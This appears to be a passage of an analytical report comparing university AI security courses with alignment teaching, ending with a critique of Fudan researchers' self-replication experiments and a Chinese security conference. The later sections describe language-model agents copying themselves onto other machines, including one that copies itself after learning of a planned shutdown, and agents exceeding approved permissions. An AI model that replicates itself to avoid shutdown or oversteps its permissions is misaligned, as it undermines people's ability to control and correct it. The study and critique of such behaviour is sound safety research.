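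Northeastern University's *CY 4100* (2025), an American course called "AI Security and Privacy", closely resembles the Chinese courses. Its calendar has fifteen sessions, not counting introductions, reviews, a guest lecture and student presentations. One is on alignment, with readings on RLHF and on Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model using a written set of principles. The other fourteen cover subjects such as adversarial examples, poisoning, membership inference, jailbreaking, watermarking and the security of agents.

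Alignment also comes up in some of those fourteen. The readings on poisoning include the sleeper agents experiment, and another session includes a paper on how further training can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend it. A security lecturer could naturally discuss alignment in these sessions. No session title mentions reward hacking or how to find out what goal a model has learned.

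City University of Hong Kong's *CS5297* is a postgraduate course planned for autumn 2025. Its topics include adversarial attacks, data poisoning, privacy, robust training and explaining a model's decisions. Ethical and social effects account for 20% of the weighting of the intended learning outcomes, but the examples given are privacy, bias and regulation. Alignment is not a listed topic, although the syllabus allows topics to change.

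Other North American courses are similar. The Naval Postgraduate School's *CS4324 Adversarial and Secure Machine Learning* covers how to attack and defend machine learning systems. In Canada, the University of New Brunswick's *Computer Science* catalogue lists a course on "adversarial learning and secure AI" with a similar description. Dartmouth's *COSC 189.40 Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning* focuses on models that don't generate text or images, which leaves little room for the usual problems of aligning a chatbot.

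The emphasis also appears outside security schools. Ma's *COMP737022* is a course on "trustworthy AI" in the School of Computer Science at Fudan University in Shanghai. Its textbook seems to be the Chinese version of Ma, Jiang and Wu's book on data and model safety. Most weeks are about attacks, defences or privacy, and none is about alignment. The schedule is undated and doesn't mention large language models, so it may describe an older version of the course.

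| Course | How students earn their marks | Sessions or topics on alignment | Examples of problems that need no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University | Project 50%, assignments 25%, presenting papers 20%, participation 5% | One session | Further training that accidentally weakens safety training |
| City University of Hong Kong | Examination 50%, assignments 39%, project 11% | None | Bias; decisions that are hard to explain |
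| *COMP737022* | Paper 60%, contest in attacking models 30%, attendance 10% | None | Ordinary corruption of inputs; unfairness |

Fudan's marking scheme rewards attacks the most openly, because almost a third of the marks come from a contest in making adversarial examples. But the paper carries twice as many marks, and for it students have to find where a published method is most vulnerable or fails completely. A student could probably use the paper to study a reward that leads a model to the wrong goal. Northeastern's project on trustworthy AI may offer a similar opportunity.

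### Rogue agents and American security training

American universities are also expanding this kind of teaching. *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (Geller, 2026) reports that new classes and professional certificates are appearing across the country, and that recent hacking by AI agents has strengthened the case for them. The article's summary describes a surge of student interest in "AI safety", while its opening is about "AI security". People mix the two up even in English, so the confusion in China can't come only from 安全 meaning both.

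A program at the University of Texas at San Antonio has the same mismatch. Texas Public Radio's *New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio* (2026) presents it as part of the response to AI agents that act on their own. But in its eight laboratory exercises, students carry out attacks and defences in a closed environment and look for weaknesses in AI-written code. The US National Science Foundation has given the project $500,000, and the university expects it to reach about 600 undergraduates and 400 graduate students a year.

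These exercises should help students catch dangerous code before anyone uses it. But students don't seem to learn from them why an agent would write such code or break into another computer without being told to. So even when an agent's own behaviour is the reason for a new program, a cybersecurity department may respond by teaching more security, which is understandable because its staff already know how to teach it.

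The American government also rewards this. According to slides from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, the National Science Foundation and a national program for cybersecurity colleges began deciding in February 2024 what AI content the colleges' degrees should include. Educators, government and industry developed two programs of study in six months, one of them on the security of AI. A related scholarship scheme followed in 2026.

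### Three other explanations

The simplest alternative to the claim is that cybersecurity departments teach security because it is their subject. Courses at Northeastern, Dartmouth and the Naval Postgraduate School support this, since they teach many of the same attacks even though these schools do not follow Chinese standards or enter China's undergraduate AI security contest. Chinese policy may still explain why content security is so prominent in some Chinese degrees.

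However, a common emphasis isn't necessarily harmless, since American security courses could be diverting students too. The effect may also depend on what else each university teaches. A student who becomes curious about sleeper agents can pursue that interest if the university offers an alignment course, but might drop it otherwise. Each syllabus describes only one course, so the syllabuses can't show which effect a course has.

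Another possibility is that alignment belongs in AI schools, in which case its absence from security degrees would matter less. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, describes Chinese alignment research that has moved beyond improving RLHF to subjects such as multi-agent systems. It also notes growing attention to testing models for power-seeking, while work on interpreting the most advanced models seems more limited. But its account doesn't show which departments the researchers work in, or whether they teach undergraduates. Ma's course also shows that a computer science school can teach AI risk mainly through attacks.

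The third explanation is that AI security courses reach students who would otherwise hear nothing about AI risk. This seems quite likely at universities where the alternative is another ordinary security elective. Planting a backdoor in a small model, for example, is useful preparation for alignment work, even if the lecturer never mentions alignment. But many students may not make the connection on their own.

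### Fudan's study of models that copy themselves

Some Chinese researchers who use methods familiar from security have studied loss of control directly. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could make a working copy of itself without help. If models could do this outside a laboratory, people might switch off one copy and leave others running. The researchers list their affiliation as Fudan's School of Computer Science, so the study isn't evidence of what a cyberspace security school produces.

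The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion. Each model ran inside a program that let it type commands, read the results and plan its next three steps. They told each model to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, then did not intervene. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy of both the model and the program was running at the end.

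Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 19% to 81% for Llama and 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen. Neither model refused the instruction. In one failed trial, a system suspected that another process was using the connection it needed and shut down the process running its own model.

The researchers staged the most dramatic result, in which a copy survived the shutdown of the original. In their scenario, a "bad actor" adds code that detects the shutdown signal and instructs the system to replicate before it stops. The paper names the signal as SIGKILL, which a Linux program can't catch, so its description of the test must be wrong or incomplete. In any case, the system was following the added instruction, which it could do without any wish to survive.

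A longer version, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, appeared in March 2025. Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems using models from companies including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and made the task harder. Each system had to log in to a server, obtain a separate virtual machine, transfer its own files there and then install software that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. The time limit was two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the others.

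Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best succeeded in 70% of trials, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. More capable models generally did better, with a correlation of 0.694 between success and scores on a general test of ability. The count of eleven could be too low, because a system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time.

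The study has several weaknesses as evidence about loss of control:

- The researchers ordered the systems to replicate. A model that copies itself on request has shown an ability, but not a goal of its own.
- They also supplied the username and password for a server on their own network. A system that had escaped would have to find a computer and get access to it.
- Pan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests by OpenAI and Google failed to bring out the models' full abilities. But the tasks differed too. OpenAI's test, for example, involved a Bitcoin wallet, so the results don't necessarily conflict.
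- The paper is careless in places. It gives the number of successful systems as eleven in one passage and nine in another.

The 2025 version also includes a scenario closer to alignment, in which a system working on an unrelated task discovers that people intend to shut it down and copies itself elsewhere without being explicitly told to. Pan and colleagues report successful cases. This is more worrying than replication on request, because nobody asked the system to take that step. But they describe the copying as a way for the system to fulfil its long-term goal, so the evidence is weaker if the model was told to finish its job at any cost than if it was simply told to finish it.

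The study does count against the stronger claim that people who work on attacks and defences ignore loss of control. Its experiments resemble a penetration test, with a target machine, credentials, a list of milestones and a log of every command. Ma's course, which includes an attack contest, is in the same school, though there is no sign that any of the study's authors took it. The study doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the courses turn some students away from alignment, which could be true even if others in the school study rogue AI.

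Zhang Zhuosheng, who teaches the Shanghai course, is another partial counterexample. He co-authored R-Judge, a test of risk recognition. An agent can create a risk without an attacker, so his research goes beyond the usual list of attacks. But, as with the Fudan study, one lecturer's research is little evidence of what his students go on to do.

### What security researchers are working on

The wider field still seems to be concerned mostly with attackers. In July 2026 the Zhongguancun Laboratory held its first annual conference on cyberspace security in Beijing, on the theme of "AI + cyberspace security". According to the news service of the education ministry, 教育部, nearly 1,000 people attended, including students. The conference had five smaller forums:

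- the security of mainstream hardware and software
- the security of internet infrastructure
- the security of large models and agents
- AI for network attack and defence
- new and basic research in cyberspace security

Wu Jianping, the laboratory's director, said that skill at network attack and defence had become an important measure of a model's ability since the release of Mythos and other models that spring. Other speakers talked about weaknesses in processors, 6G networks and trusted identities for AI agents. The cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun (王小云) perhaps came closest to alignment when she listed the "controllability" of algorithms (算法的可控性) among the growing problems. But she proposed building a theory of AI security from the methods of codebreaking.

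Someone may well have discussed alignment in the forum on models and agents without the short news report mentioning it. But the program suggests a student at such an event would notice that two of the five forums had AI in their titles or as their main subject, and that one of those was about using it for attack and defence.

*Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps new research directions in the field, including automatic discovery of vulnerabilities, intelligent network defence, and the security of models, agents and robots. It does not list alignment as a separate direction. The seven researchers come from Peking University, Zhejiang University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

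Chen and colleagues worry about agents that get out of control, for example by breaking a task into steps the user never approved or calling outside tools with more authority than they need. They want independent evaluators and limits on permissions enforced outside the model, partly because a model's assessment of its own behaviour isn't reliable. An alignment researcher would probably support both measures, though limits on permissions don't reveal an agent's goal.

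Chen and colleagues' advice on education follows the same priorities. They recommend "AI security" as an interdisciplinary subject, for people who understand software or data security and can also manage large models and agents. Students would practise at national training bases, in exercises where AI agents attack and defend against each other. A lecturer could use such an exercise to ask why an agent took a step that nobody had ordered, but Chen and colleagues propose it to prepare people to deal with AI attacks.
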